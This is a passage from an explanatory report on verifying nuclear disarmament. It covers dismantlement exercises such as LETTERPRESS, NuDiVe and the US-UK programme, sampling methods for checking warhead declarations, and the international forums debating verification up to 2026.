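Inspectors have to infer step 8 from what enters and leaves the room. If a warhead went into an empty room, and its fissile material and explosive came out in separate containers with nothing left behind, someone must have taken the warhead apart.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, lists five measurements that could support this conclusion:

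- Fissile material is present in its own container.
- Explosive is absent from that container.
- Explosive is present in its own container.
- Fissile material is absent from that container.
- All the fissile material from the warhead is in the container declared to hold it.

Presence is the easiest to confirm because a signal above an agreed threshold is enough. Absence is harder, since shielding could also explain the lack of a signal. Checking that all the fissile material is there is the most useful and probably the most difficult. A presence check with a threshold of 500 grams, for example, would still pass a container if the host had removed three kilograms from a four-kilogram pit.

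Inspectors can search for the missing material elsewhere, but they then have to define where to look. They can also compare the amount that went in with the amount that came out, but the agency says the technology for this is not fully developed. If that comparison worked, inspectors might only need to confirm in addition that the fissile-material container held no explosive.

For now, inspectors would have to search the room before and after dismantlement, as the British team did in Norway in 2009. Ideally, the second search would take place after the fissile material and explosive had left the room but before any other container did. The walkthrough participants expected that classified information would prevent inspectors from examining or touching the inner walls. One participant noted that hidden material is useful to the host only if someone can later remove it unseen, so seals on the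 exits and cameras outside make up for some of what a search might miss.

### LETTERPRESS and the road to the plant

Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, working as the Quad, rehearsed an earlier part of the process in an exercise called LETTERPRESS. It covered the period between a warhead's removal from deployment and its delivery for dismantlement, according to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018). After two years of preparation, the Quad held the exercise in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a British air base that once stored nuclear weapons.

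Four of the organisers, Benz, Allen, af Ekenstam and Hutsveit, describe the exercise in the journal of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research (*Bulletin No.58*, 2019). About fifty people from the four countries planned, played or evaluated it. In the scenario, two nuclear-weapon states had agreed to large reductions and had brought two neighbours without nuclear weapons into the inspectorate. The casing of a WE177, a historical British gravity bomb, represented a weapon called the B5.

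The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors confirmed that the chain of custody was intact at two bunkers, one for B5s awaiting dismantlement and one for measurements and equipment.
2. They took a radiation template from a B5 declared to be in the active stockpile. They used the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), an American instrument with an information barrier.
3. They recorded an identifier for each B5 declared for dismantlement and compared its radiation with the template. They also used the British and Norwegian information barrier to check the declared plutonium ratio.
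4. They chose a bunker at random from those declared empty and measured neutrons there to confirm that it held no B5.
5. They sealed the B5s selected for dismantlement before transport, then checked identifiers, seals and radiation again on arrival.

Unlike the template, the attribute check gave the inspectors some independent reason to accept the reference item. Using the template also required the host to declare that all B5s had similar radiation profiles. If profiles varied in a real stockpile, the host might have to declare subtypes, and monitoring their movements could reveal military operations. A broader template would avoid this but make a match less convincing.

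The exercise did not settle how the random check of a bunker would work in practice. Negotiators would have to decide which buildings inspectors could choose, how to stop movement around the site and how quickly the host must open a door. A real base cannot always halt an operation at once, but any delay would give a dishonest host time to move a bomb.

Some B5s passing through the site were going for refurbishment and would stay in service, so inspectors had to keep the bombs for dismantlement distinct from them. The host reported each journey between sites only afterwards, within five days. During the exercise, people from nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states used the same instruments and procedures in a former weapons store. The organisers considered the exercise a success for a multilateral inspectorate.

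### The inspection that failed at Jülich

France and Germany organised two exercises, both called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification), at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part in September 2019, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*. They used a radioactive surrogate and focused on procedures for one of the first inspections under a fictional treaty. Universität Hamburg reports that it took a long time to put the portal monitor and cameras into service and to apply and check adhesive seals. To search the room, a host had to sweep the walls and floor with a hand-held detector while an inspector gave instructions. The evaluators recommended more flexibility.

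The second exercise ran from 4 to 8 April 2022, with experts from 11 countries playing hosts and inspectors in the fictional state of Ipindovia. To save time, the organisers assumed that an earlier inspection had left the cameras, portal monitor and some seals in place. The surrogate contained californium-252 and barium-133 to imitate about 50 grams of plutonium. The exercise used no explosive because the building could not accommodate it, and the dismantlement was imaginary.

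The inspectors had better equipment this time. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency supplied a gamma-ray camera that could image radiation from hard-to-reach parts of the room. The camera largely replaced the hand-held gamma search and was less prone to human error. Sandia National Laboratories supplied TRIS, which the teams used to confirm that the item arriving for dismantlement matched a template recorded earlier.

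The procedure required the teams to seal the container of fissile material in the dismantlement room immediately after the imaginary dismantlement. Instead, they agreed to seal and remove the empty warhead container and the container of other components first. The hosts then proposed sealing the fissile material container in the equipment room, because they mistakenly thought the process required the camera terminal in that room. The inspectors present agreed without consulting their team leader.

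The container therefore travelled unsealed into a room that nobody had checked for radiation or possible diversion routes. A single inspector watched it there, with several hosts present. One of the room's two cameras failed for a few minutes, and the terminal for the electronic seal developed a fault. Technical staff brought in a replacement terminal that neither team had declared authenticated.

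On the last day, the inspectors said they could not confirm that no material had been diverted during the dismantlement. A host had leaned over the open container and could have removed something, and nobody had searched the cart for attached material. The inspectors were also reluctant to rely entirely on their own colleagues, who might have been distracted or even open to bribery or coercion. The hosts accepted some of the blame but remained confident that no material had gone missing.

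This incident shows that some mistakes are much harder to repair than others. Inspectors can search a room again, but they cannot go back and watch a container that was left unsealed. The team made a new template of the fissile-material container only after the break, so the template recorded whatever was in the container by then. No one had planned the incident, and nothing suggests that anyone diverted material, so it doesn't show how well inspectors would detect a deliberate attempt.

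The evaluators blamed poor preparation for much of the trouble. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and several participants were new to verification. A short checklist had drawn attention away from the full procedures, and the two documents gave conflicting limits on how many people could be in the controlled area. Organisers, technical staff and guests also crowded the rooms. Inspectors had to wear hot protective suits that made communication harder, and some hosts used WhatsApp instead of the radios provided.

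In another serious breach, the inspectors asked the hosts to copy files to a storage device the inspectors had brought, and the hosts connected it to the supposedly secure terminal. Malicious software on the device could have compromised the terminal's records.

After this exercise, the evaluators wanted stricter adherence to procedure, at least two inspectors for every task, and perhaps a controller who could intervene. The earlier call for flexibility still makes sense for tasks such as an extra room search, but not for handling an unsealed container. A controller would make exercises run more smoothly but might hide mistakes that no one would be there to correct in a real inspection.

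### Testing the detectors at Mol

The Belgian Nuclear Research Centre ran a test at Mol from 9 to 26 September 2019. Ten teams brought gamma-ray and neutron instruments to measure real nuclear material, according to *Results of the SCK CEN Exercise for Disarmament Verification* (2021). The material was mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium oxides. It contained up to 14 percent plutonium by weight, and up to 93 percent of that plutonium was plutonium-239, about the level in weapons. Teams could choose how much fuel to measure and whether to shield it.

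This let them compare instruments under known conditions, which is useful before an inspection. The fuel was also a closer substitute for weapons plutonium than californium and barium. But the rods were not a warhead, and a team that chooses its own shielding has an easier task than an inspector whose host may want to deceive. A second campaign at Mol, from 11 to 29 September 2023, partly addressed this weakness. *Results of the BeCamp2 Measurement Campaign* describes ten teams measuring unknown items with various shielding and radioactive sources, including uranium-235 as well as plutonium.

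The main multinational exercises compare as follows:

| Exercise | What participants tested | What failed, took too long or stayed unresolved | What was artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough, 2017 | The logic of steps 6–10 | Detecting explosive and uranium, and deciding how much confidence is enough | No objects or equipment, and a fully cooperative host |
| LETTERPRESS, 2017 | Storage, transport, templates and a search of an "empty" bunker | How to choose and freeze a site for inspection, and what to do if warheads of one type vary | A fictional treaty and a bomb casing in place of a weapon |
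| NuDiVe, 2019 | Procedures for monitoring dismantlement | Slow seals, camera and portal set-up, and hand-held searches | A radioactive surrogate and no explosive |
| NuDiVe, 2022 | The same task with more advanced equipment | Custody of the unsealed container, communication, and seals again | A small surrogate, no explosive, and an imaginary dismantlement |
| Mol, 2019 | Gamma-ray and neutron instruments | The effect of a host who chooses the shielding | Fuel in place of warheads, and known material |

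Seals have caused delays in three exercises, including the British and Norwegian one in 2009. The NuDiVe evaluators suggested that inspectors first work out which routes someone might use to remove the particular item, then seal only those. That would probably save more time than a faster seal.

### What Britain and the United States could test

None of the mixed groups could test its methods on a real warhead and check whether the results were correct. Britain and the United States could, because their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement lets them exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. If an experimental information barrier failed, any classified information it revealed would reach only people authorized to receive it.

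The National Nuclear Security Administration describes the first 15 years of the joint US-British programme, which began in 2000. In April 2001, specialists from both countries measured warheads and components at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment during an actual dismantlement programme. In 2005, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, they measured classified and unclassified objects without knowing what the objects were. They decided whether the measurements supported, contradicted or left open each declaration about an object before the organisers revealed the contents. Each technique could confirm only some of the declared attributes.

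Mixed groups can also hold blind tests, as one did in the second campaign at Mol. But they cannot use classified weapon components or reveal a weapon's design afterwards to explain a wrong answer.

The two countries also practised inspections at working weapons plants. During a 2008 exercise at Burghfield in England, a physicist from Livermore did the information barrier's work by hand. The teams therefore didn't have to build a finished device first, but a person had to see the secret data. After an earlier exercise at Pantex, the teams concluded that they could not have given the same degree of access at an unclassified level. This limit is important for non-nuclear-weapon states, whose inspectors could not receive the classified part of that access.

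Their most complete rehearsal ended in November 2011 with a monitored dismantlement in an operational British nuclear facility. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the Americans played the state of Tachonia and the British played Avalonia, whose warhead was to be dismantled. The teams had negotiated the equipment and monitoring procedures beforehand. The device was a detailed mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosive, and it resembled a warhead much more closely than the source at Jülich did.

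To control the work, the teams created a "room within a room" around the dismantlement, using cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation portals. The exercise also showed that an American instrument for estimating the minimum mass of plutonium could err, because its result depended heavily on assumptions about the object. The partners measured the same mock-up again in 2013, and in 2014 they measured its fissile material in several shapes. These measurements, which a group limited to cobalt or californium could not have made, helped them investigate such errors.

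The National Nuclear Security Administration concludes from this programme that nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states could work together on verification, although doing so would be exceptionally challenging. The programme provides the strongest evidence so far that instruments can provide useful information about real warheads. But non-nuclear-weapon states cannot examine the classified results, so they have to rely on the weapon states' account of them.

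## How could inspectors check a whole arsenal?

Even if inspectors follow one warhead through dismantlement, they do not learn how many others the host has. For that they need a baseline declaration, which lists everything the treaty covers, including the number, types and locations of the warheads. The declaration is correct if every item on it is what the host claims, and complete if the host has left nothing out.

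A state's declaration of 500 warheads is correct but incomplete if all 500 are real and the state has 20 more. It is complete but incorrect if 20 of the 500 are dummies and the state has no other warheads.

Before Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, IAEA inspectors had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, according to Mayhew and colleagues. The discovery showed the agency how much it matters to look for undeclared activity too. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which states report on much more of their nuclear industry and inspectors can go beyond the declared facilities. Inspections under treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly checked whether declared weapons match their description. Inspectors under a treaty on whole arsenals would also have to look for undeclared weapons.

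Negotiators would first have to agree on which warheads a state must declare. Mayhew and colleagues describe a three-day workshop where 25 diplomats, officials and military experts from states with and without nuclear weapons debated whether a declaration should cover all warheads or only those the treaty limits. A host would find the narrower list easier to accept, but if inspectors found an unlisted warhead, they could not tell whether it broke the treaty.

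### Ipindovia's 500 warheads

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification began studying whole arsenals in its third phase, after mapping the 14 steps in a single warhead's retirement. Its scenario uses Ipindovia, a fictional nuclear-weapon state with 500 warheads that has joined an agreement with several other countries. Switzerland and the United States describe two versions. The Reductions Working Group studies one in which Ipindovia goes from 500 warheads to zero, and the Limitations Working Group studies one in which it stays at 500. Two more groups work on concepts and technology for both versions.

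The versions give Ipindovia reasons to cheat in different ways. If it has promised to go to zero and other states have a good idea of its total, it gains by listing dummies, because each dummy it "dismantles" lets it keep a real warhead while the listed total still matches what they expect. If it may keep 500, a dummy only takes up a place that a real warhead could fill, so Ipindovia would do better to leave extra warheads off the list.

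The groups' work partly reflects this difference. NTI's *IPNDV Convenes in Budapest for Working Meeting* (2023) reports that the limitations group studied how warheads would move around the country, including at submarine bases, and how inspections of the central store would change with the level of access. The reductions group looked for points where someone could divert material, then identified the most important procedures and technologies for each stage. The concepts group discussed how different aspects of confidence affect verification.

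After ten years, the Partnership concluded that it had identified a substantial toolkit for verifying limits, reductions and dismantlement. *10 Years of Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Bufford, 2024) describes the results as a menu of options rather than a ready-made regime, and stresses that negotiators need to consider how to combine inspections and monitoring efficiently. Having a method for each task is useful, but it does not establish how likely inspectors are to notice five missing warheads out of 500, which a government would want to know before giving up its own.

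### Checking a sample

For a declaration's correctness, at least, inspectors can calculate the odds. Measuring all 500 warheads would take a long time and disrupt the host's bases, so they would pick some at random. If the list has N items, D of them are false and inspectors check n, the chance that they miss every false one is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Suppose 25 of Ipindovia's 500 items are false. Inspectors who check 56 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 are false, they have to check 225 for the same chance. If one is false, they have to check 475, because the chance of picking it is simply the share of the list that they check.

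Checking a small sample of warheads is enough to expose large-scale cheating, since finding one dummy proves the declaration wrong. If the arsenal contained only one dummy, a small sample would probably miss it.

This calculation is valid only if inspectors recognise every fake they check. If they recognise only half, they need to check about 110 items instead of 56 to catch a host with 25 fakes. If there is only one fake, checking all 500 items once would give them a 50 percent chance of finding it. The host must also be unable to replace a fake with a real warhead after the inspectors choose which items to check. The LETTERPRESS exercise did not resolve how to prevent this.

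None of this helps find undeclared warheads, because a random draw can only pick items that are on the list. If Ipindovia has 520 warheads and lists only 500 of them, inspectors could check all 500 and find nothing wrong without detecting the other 20.

### Looking for what is not on the list

Inspectors have to search sites to find undeclared warheads. Several past treaties allowed challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that should have no banned or limited items. Satellites and other intelligence can help inspectors decide where to look, although a warhead is much harder to see than a missile.

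Confirming that a place holds no warheads is in one respect easier than confirming that a container holds one. If the host is telling the truth, there is no weapon design to protect, so it has less reason to object to an ordinary detector. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2024) describes a field test in March 2023 called the Menzingen Verification Experiment. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, working with the Swiss Army and others, tested practical procedures for verifying that a storage site held no nuclear weapons.

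But a list of sites has the same weakness as a list of warheads. Suppose a state declares 40 bunkers empty but hides warheads in one. Inspectors who visit four at random have a 10 percent chance of choosing the right one. If the warheads are instead in an unlisted warehouse, those visits cannot find them.

Inspectors could also study a state's old production plants and their records to estimate how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium it has ever made, a method called nuclear archaeology. NTI's *Innovating Verification* treats it as a tool for preparing and checking declarations. If the estimate is well above the amount in declared warheads, stores and waste, the state would need to explain the difference.

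### What South Africa could show, and what it could not

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled its six bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991, and President de Klerk did not reveal them until 1993. Inspectors had to find out whether South Africa's account of its weapons programme was complete, with no warheads left to count, sample or follow through a dismantlement plant.

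South Africa gave the IAEA "any time, anywhere" access. According to Mayhew and colleagues, inspectors used it to reconstruct South Africa's nuclear history and verify that the country had identified and ended all its weapons work. Nuclear-weapon states have offered one another far less access, and their treaties let inspectors do only what the text explicitly allows.

The inspectors found no sign that anything was missing, but they could not prove that nothing was. They could compare the enriched uranium they found with an estimate of how much South Africa had produced, but such an estimate always has a margin of error. For a plant that had made 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, an error of 3 percent would be 30 kilograms, which could be enough for a bomb. Open access lets inspectors compare more records, visit more buildings and question more people, which can narrow the margin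 but not eliminate it.

South Africa was also an unusually easy case because it had a small programme and no remaining arsenal to protect. For a state that had made 100 tonnes of plutonium, an error of 1 percent would be a tonne, enough for 250 pits of four kilograms each. A state with warheads still in service would also refuse inspectors access to many of the kinds of places that South Africa let them see.

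### Tracking warheads without measuring them

Some proposals begin by keeping track of warheads and leave measuring them for later. In *An Alternative Framework for the Control of Nuclear Materials*, Rinne (1999) proposed a Nuclear Weapons Control Treaty, which he called New Court after its initials. He thought control mattered more than numbers, because the explosion of a single weapon would be an international catastrophe. The treaty would have focused on protecting warheads and material from unintended or unauthorised use rather than eliminating them.

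The Warhead Passport is a newer proposal from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), an American research institute. Perry and Zhukov developed its cryptography, and the Center's experts demonstrated a proof of concept in December 2022. The experts drew partly on work in Russia between the 1990s and 2013, when an American programme to improve nuclear security involved specialists in Russia's systems for managing its warhead inventory.

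Mayhew and colleagues explain what the two proposals have in common:

1. Each state declares the number, types and locations of its warheads.
2. The treaty designates the sites where warheads may be, such as bases, stores and maintenance plants.
3. Sensors, seals and cameras show whether any declared item leaves those sites.
4. The states exchange selected information about each item by secure means.

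Nobody measures what is inside the containers, so the equipment cannot leak a warhead's design. Mayhew and colleagues expect nuclear-weapon states and their allies to accept tracking more readily than measurement. Tracking could also cover short-range weapons, which past treaties left outside formal verification, as Perry and Zhukov point out. If the states later agreed to dismantle some of the warheads, inspectors would already have a record of where each had been.

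The main weakness is in how warheads are first entered into the system. It will track a dummy that a state enters as a warhead and miss any warhead the state never enters. Neither proposal verifies that a container holds a warhead or that anyone has dismantled one. Supporters count on foreign intelligence to deter large-scale faking, but this is less convincing for small weapons in storage, because outsiders can only estimate their numbers.

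*Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2024) proposes that the states compare the passports with data from the vehicles and handling equipment used to move warheads. If a warhead hoist was in use on a day when no passport recorded a movement, the host would have to explain why. This could expose an unlisted warhead that shared equipment with listed ones, but not one that stayed in a separate bunker and never moved.

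Electronic records also depend on data that the host supplies and keeps. Participants in the workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe wanted the passport system to be isolated from open networks and able to detect tampering. One group combined it with a baseline declaration, on-site inspections and further inspections whenever the records did not match. Participants also discussed whether non-nuclear-weapon states needed the full passports or only totals and coded data. With totals alone, a state could check the arithmetic but could not identify a suspicious movement and ask to inspect the warhead.

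### Fewer warheads, higher stakes

Mayhew and colleagues give the usual standard for verification as an acceptable chance of detecting a significant violation, so it does not have to catch every one. Each government decides what "acceptable" and "significant" mean before negotiators agree on common definitions.

As arsenals shrink, smaller violations become significant, because a few hidden warheads matter more when other states have few or none. If every other state had given up its nuclear weapons, a state with ten warheads could threaten any of them without fear of nuclear retaliation.

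This affects how much of an arsenal inspectors have to check. Applying the Trilateral Initiative's 1 percent benchmark to declared warheads, and assuming that inspectors recognise every fake, gives these figures:

| Warheads declared | False items, at 1 percent | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Share of warheads checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 288 | 7% |
| 500 | 5 | 225 | 45% |
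| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95% |

As an arsenal shrinks, inspectors need fewer checks, but the host has to open a much larger share of its warheads to inspection. A government that could tolerate inspection of 7 percent of its warheads might well refuse inspection of 95 percent when it has few left.

Checking that a declaration is complete becomes even harder as a state dismantles its warheads, because the uncertainty about its past production does not shrink. The state with 100 tonnes of plutonium would still have an unexplained tonne after cutting its arsenal to ten warheads. That tonne is enough for another 250, which would have made a limited difference when the state had thousands but would be 25 times the declared arsenal after the cuts.

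Eliminating all warheads has some advantages for inspectors. Any warhead they find is a violation, whatever its serial number. Mayhew and colleagues also suggest that complete elimination may be easier to verify than a limit, because a state has fewer military secrets to protect once the weapons are gone. But inspectors would need much wider access. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) expect this to include all the relevant facilities, many of the staff and a wide range of documents, and still doubt that inspectors could confirm that a state had declared every warhead.

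Mayhew and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of a series of treaties, each with its own verification system, instead of one system designed to last until no warheads remain. Inspectors could then ask for more access as the number of warheads fell, and would have years of declarations to check against one another before the last warheads were dismantled.

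## Which states take part, and who sets the agenda?

Governments work on disarmament verification in several forums. The United States founded a partnership of about thirty countries, the United Nations has convened expert groups, and members of two treaties discuss verification at their conferences. Each forum has its own rules about who may join and who can block a decision, and important states stay out of some forums.

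### The Partnership and its absentees

The United States launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014. Bieniawski's *Third Plenary of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Advances Discussions* describes it as a public-private partnership between the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation. Other members host many of the meetings. Japan hosted the third plenary, Canada the seventh, and Norway a working meeting in June 2025.

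Switzerland and the United States explain that the partners started with dismantlement because they judged it the most essential and most difficult task. That choice set the agenda for the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, which produced the map of 14 steps. The second phase ran from March 2018 to December 2019 and included five exercises and technology demonstrations, according to NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*. In the third phase, from 2020 to 2025, one group first studied inspections from the inspector's side and another from the host's. After two years, the partners replaced these two groups with the groups that study whole arsenals.

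Membership has grown slowly. Twenty-five countries, the Holy See and the European Union attended the third plenary. NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Concludes in Ottawa* reports 24 countries and the European Union at the seventh, in December 2019. By May 2024 the Partnership had 30 members, including the Holy See, plus the European Union. Half of the 30 belong to NATO. Nigeria is the only African member, so the Partnership lacks South Africa's experience of giving up nuclear weapons.

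China and Russia observed the first phase but took no part in the second, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). The nuclear-weapon states still taking part are France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are allies. The Partnership can therefore learn what their security officials would accept. It has much less chance of learning this about Russia and China, the two countries that many of its members would most want to inspect. The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* reports continuing efforts to bring in more countries, with and without nuclear weapons.

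It is unclear whether the fourth phase has begun. In 2024 the partners hoped to launch it in early 2026. At Oslo in June 2025 they identified possible subjects for it, including exercises on transporting warheads, more use of satellites and other national intelligence, and new technologies. In spring 2026 Mayhew and colleagues were still urging governments to support the Partnership.

The United States' current role in the Partnership is just as unclear. In May 2024, it and Switzerland wrote that all states should also support verification work in other forums. A new administration took office in January 2025, and that autumn the United States voted against creating a new forum at the United Nations. The vote did not end its membership in the Partnership, but other members can no longer assume that the United States, as the founder, wants this work to spread.

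### Expert groups with 25 vetoes

Russia and China have been more willing to work on verification at the United Nations. A first UN group of governmental experts met in 2018 and 2019 to consider how verification could advance disarmament. A second held four one-week sessions in Geneva between February 2022 and May 2023. Its final report, *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023), lists 25 members from all five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, and 18 countries without nuclear weapons, including Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

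Officially, the experts acted in a personal capacity, but most were diplomats or foreign ministry officials. One exception was Irmgard Niemeyer of Forschungszentrum Jülich, where the NuDiVe exercises took place. The chair, Jørn Osmundsen of Norway, held two open meetings in New York so that countries without a seat could comment.

The group took decisions by consensus, so any expert could keep a sentence out of the report. It agreed on a working definition of disarmament verification, the importance of building trust, and the usefulness of further work. It also discussed whether the United Nations should have a more technical group. In the report's summary, it recognised "the amount of work done" on that idea but did not recommend creating such a group.

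Including everyone requires such caution. A statement that American, Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani officials all accept is useful to future negotiators because none of those governments can easily call it a Western idea. But it is unlikely to settle a question on which they disagree, such as how much an inspector should see.

### Resolution 80/53

Brazil and Norway took the idea of a technical group to the UN General Assembly in autumn 2025. The text of their resolution, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), creates a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification on these terms:

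- Governments nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General selects 21 of them for their technical expertise, with regard to geography and gender balance.
- Members serve in a personal capacity, and their work does not commit any government in later negotiations.
- The group meets for four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029.
- Members try to reach consensus on their report, but anyone who disagrees can include a separate view.
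- The General Assembly then considers whether to extend the group's work.

The biggest change from the earlier groups is that a member who disagrees with a conclusion can include a separate view but can no longer keep the conclusion out of the report, as a single expert could with the 2023 report. The resolution reserves no seats for nuclear-weapon states, so in principle the group could report without anyone who has worked on a warhead. That would make its advice less convincing to states that have nuclear weapons.

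The proposed programme covers eight subjects: declarations, the removal of warheads from deployment, dismantlement, secret forms of nuclear material, weapons plants, international safeguards, the completeness of a former weapon state's declaration, and missiles and other means of delivery. The group has eight weeks of meetings, or about a week for each subject, so it will have little time for original research and will depend heavily on others' earlier work.

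The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, approved the draft on 31 October 2025. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026), for a conference at Uppsala University, gives the vote as 167 in favour, with Russia and the United States against. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports that Russia and the United States again voted against it, Iran and Israel abstained, and North Korea and Syria did not vote. Its survey covers all the nuclear-armed states, so China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan appear to have voted in favour.

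The vote totals do not show why Russia and the United States objected. Both had experts in the group that unanimously adopted the 2023 report. They may have objected because they would have no veto over the new group's conclusions, but this is a guess. The two countries have by far the largest arsenals and the most experience of inspecting each other, and they have not endorsed the new group. It can meet without their support, but it would be much weaker if they nominated no experts.

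China stayed out of the Partnership after the first phase but seems to have supported the UN group. It may prefer a body that the United States did not set up. Supporting the group also commits China to very little, since the resolution gives the experts no right to visit a weapons site or ask for secret data.

At the same session, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, by 147 votes to 5 with 26 abstentions. One paragraph stresses the importance of verification partnerships between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. The resolution also covers more contentious matters, including nuclear testing and North Korea, so the lower vote is weak evidence of how much states support joint verification.

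### Preparing people before 2027

Some researchers are trying to give the new UN group a head start. Kim Westerich-Fellner of Forschungszentrum Jülich and Michael Biontino introduced the Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification (EXPAND) at the Uppsala conference in June 2026. This non-governmental panel of international experts aims to review existing and new verification methods, identify gaps and suggest further research. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced in *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) that EXPAND will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026.

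The UN group has only eight weeks of meetings, so it could use a reliable review of this kind. The panel may also influence what the group discusses. The UN experts will receive literature and options on the questions the panel examines in detail, but someone else will have to do that work for any question it leaves out. This influence is legitimate, but governments outside the panel have good reason to ask who chooses its subjects.

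At the same conference, Grant Christopher and Noel Stott presented a paper on the UN group. They expect the group to play a role in education and help more countries acquire the necessary skills, and they see it as a chance for academics and civil society to put proposals to the wider UN membership. Diplomats call this kind of training capacity-building, which in disarmament verification means helping a country train people who can judge a procedure, use the instruments or negotiate an inspection.

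Africa has much of the need for verification expertise and some unusual experience in the field. On 13 and 14 April 2026, the University of the Western Cape held a workshop in Cape Town on verification expertise in non-nuclear-weapon states. The African Nuclear Disarmament Verification Research and Innovation Hub helped organise it, as did VERTIC, which had observed the UK–Norway exercises.

ONN's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026) summarises a talk by its director, who co-authored VERTIC's study of the UK–Norway Initiative and was a consultant to the second UN expert group. Persbo told the workshop that many of the technical solutions for verifying warheads already exist, and that the main difficulty is combining them into a system that is credible, practical and politically acceptable. He argued that more participants would increase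 confidence and share the costs, and he named political will as the central problem.

Persbo's claim about the technology is a little optimistic, because it is still hard to detect explosives, confirm uranium or authenticate an instrument. His point about participation is stronger. If only a few rich countries have people who can understand an inspection report, most governments will have to trust someone else's reading of it, even if they formally take part in the system.

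A two-day workshop can introduce the subject but is too short to train inspectors. Inexperience and poor preparation contributed to a broken chain of custody in the second exercise at Jülich, so trainees need repeated practice with real seals and instruments. Negotiators need training too. The Swiss government supported the project behind *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, and VCDNP's *Report Launch* (2026) notes that participants in its workshop came from all the UN's regional groups.

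### The NPT conference of 2026

The NPT is the only one of these forums in which all five nuclear-weapon states have a legal duty to negotiate on disarmament. Its members hold a review conference about every five years and decide its outcome by consensus. The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April and ended four weeks later, the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. The next one is in 2031.

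Members of the review conference could not settle their differences over Iran, and its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the outcome document forward for adoption. Verification did not cause this failure. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last of the president's four drafts kept its reference to verification but dropped stronger passages on other subjects, including a successor to New START and a halt to producing fissile material.

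The American representative said that the United States had been ready to accept the final draft, and his Russian colleague regretted that the president had not presented it. So neither country seems to regard a general mention of verification in a declaration as a threat. A group of experts is much harder for them to support, because it may write something they don't want.

Switzerland and the United States had asked the conference to endorse further verification work. An endorsement from 191 parties would have helped officials defend the budget for that work, but the conference required consensus, and a dispute over one country's nuclear programme was enough to prevent the endorsement.

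### A treaty that the weapon states have not joined

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from having nuclear weapons and had 74 parties by October 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Kazakhstan, Mexico and Nigeria are among the countries that belong to both the treaty and the Partnership.

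Article 4 of the treaty covers verifying that a nuclear-armed state has eliminated its weapons. In January 2025 the co-chairs of a working group on this article published a report that takes a different approach from the Partnership's. According to a summary by the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, they argue that verification should be as simple as possible and concentrate on fissile material. The state would take political steps to show that it was irreversibly committed to disarmament, and the IAEA would then monitor its material and production plants. The co-chairs maintain that other members would not need sensitive information about the weapons.

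This approach avoids many of the problems with information barriers and templates, but it works best for a state that gives up all its warheads. If a state kept some, inspectors could not measure the material inside them without risking the secrets the Partnership is trying to protect.

The approach also does not establish whether the state has declared all its material. Political commitment might make cheating less likely, but it does not help inspectors find undeclared material.

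The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* (2025) reports that members chose South Africa to preside. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, and agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. The declaration rejected nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

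In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) lists verification among the areas where the conference made progress. Kawasaki supports the treaty, and it is too soon to say how much will change in practice. The treaty's members can also agree more easily because none of them has a warhead to open to inspection.

### Who can say no

The forums differ most in who can stop them and how close their participants get to a weapon:

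| Forum | Who takes part | What participants can examine | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
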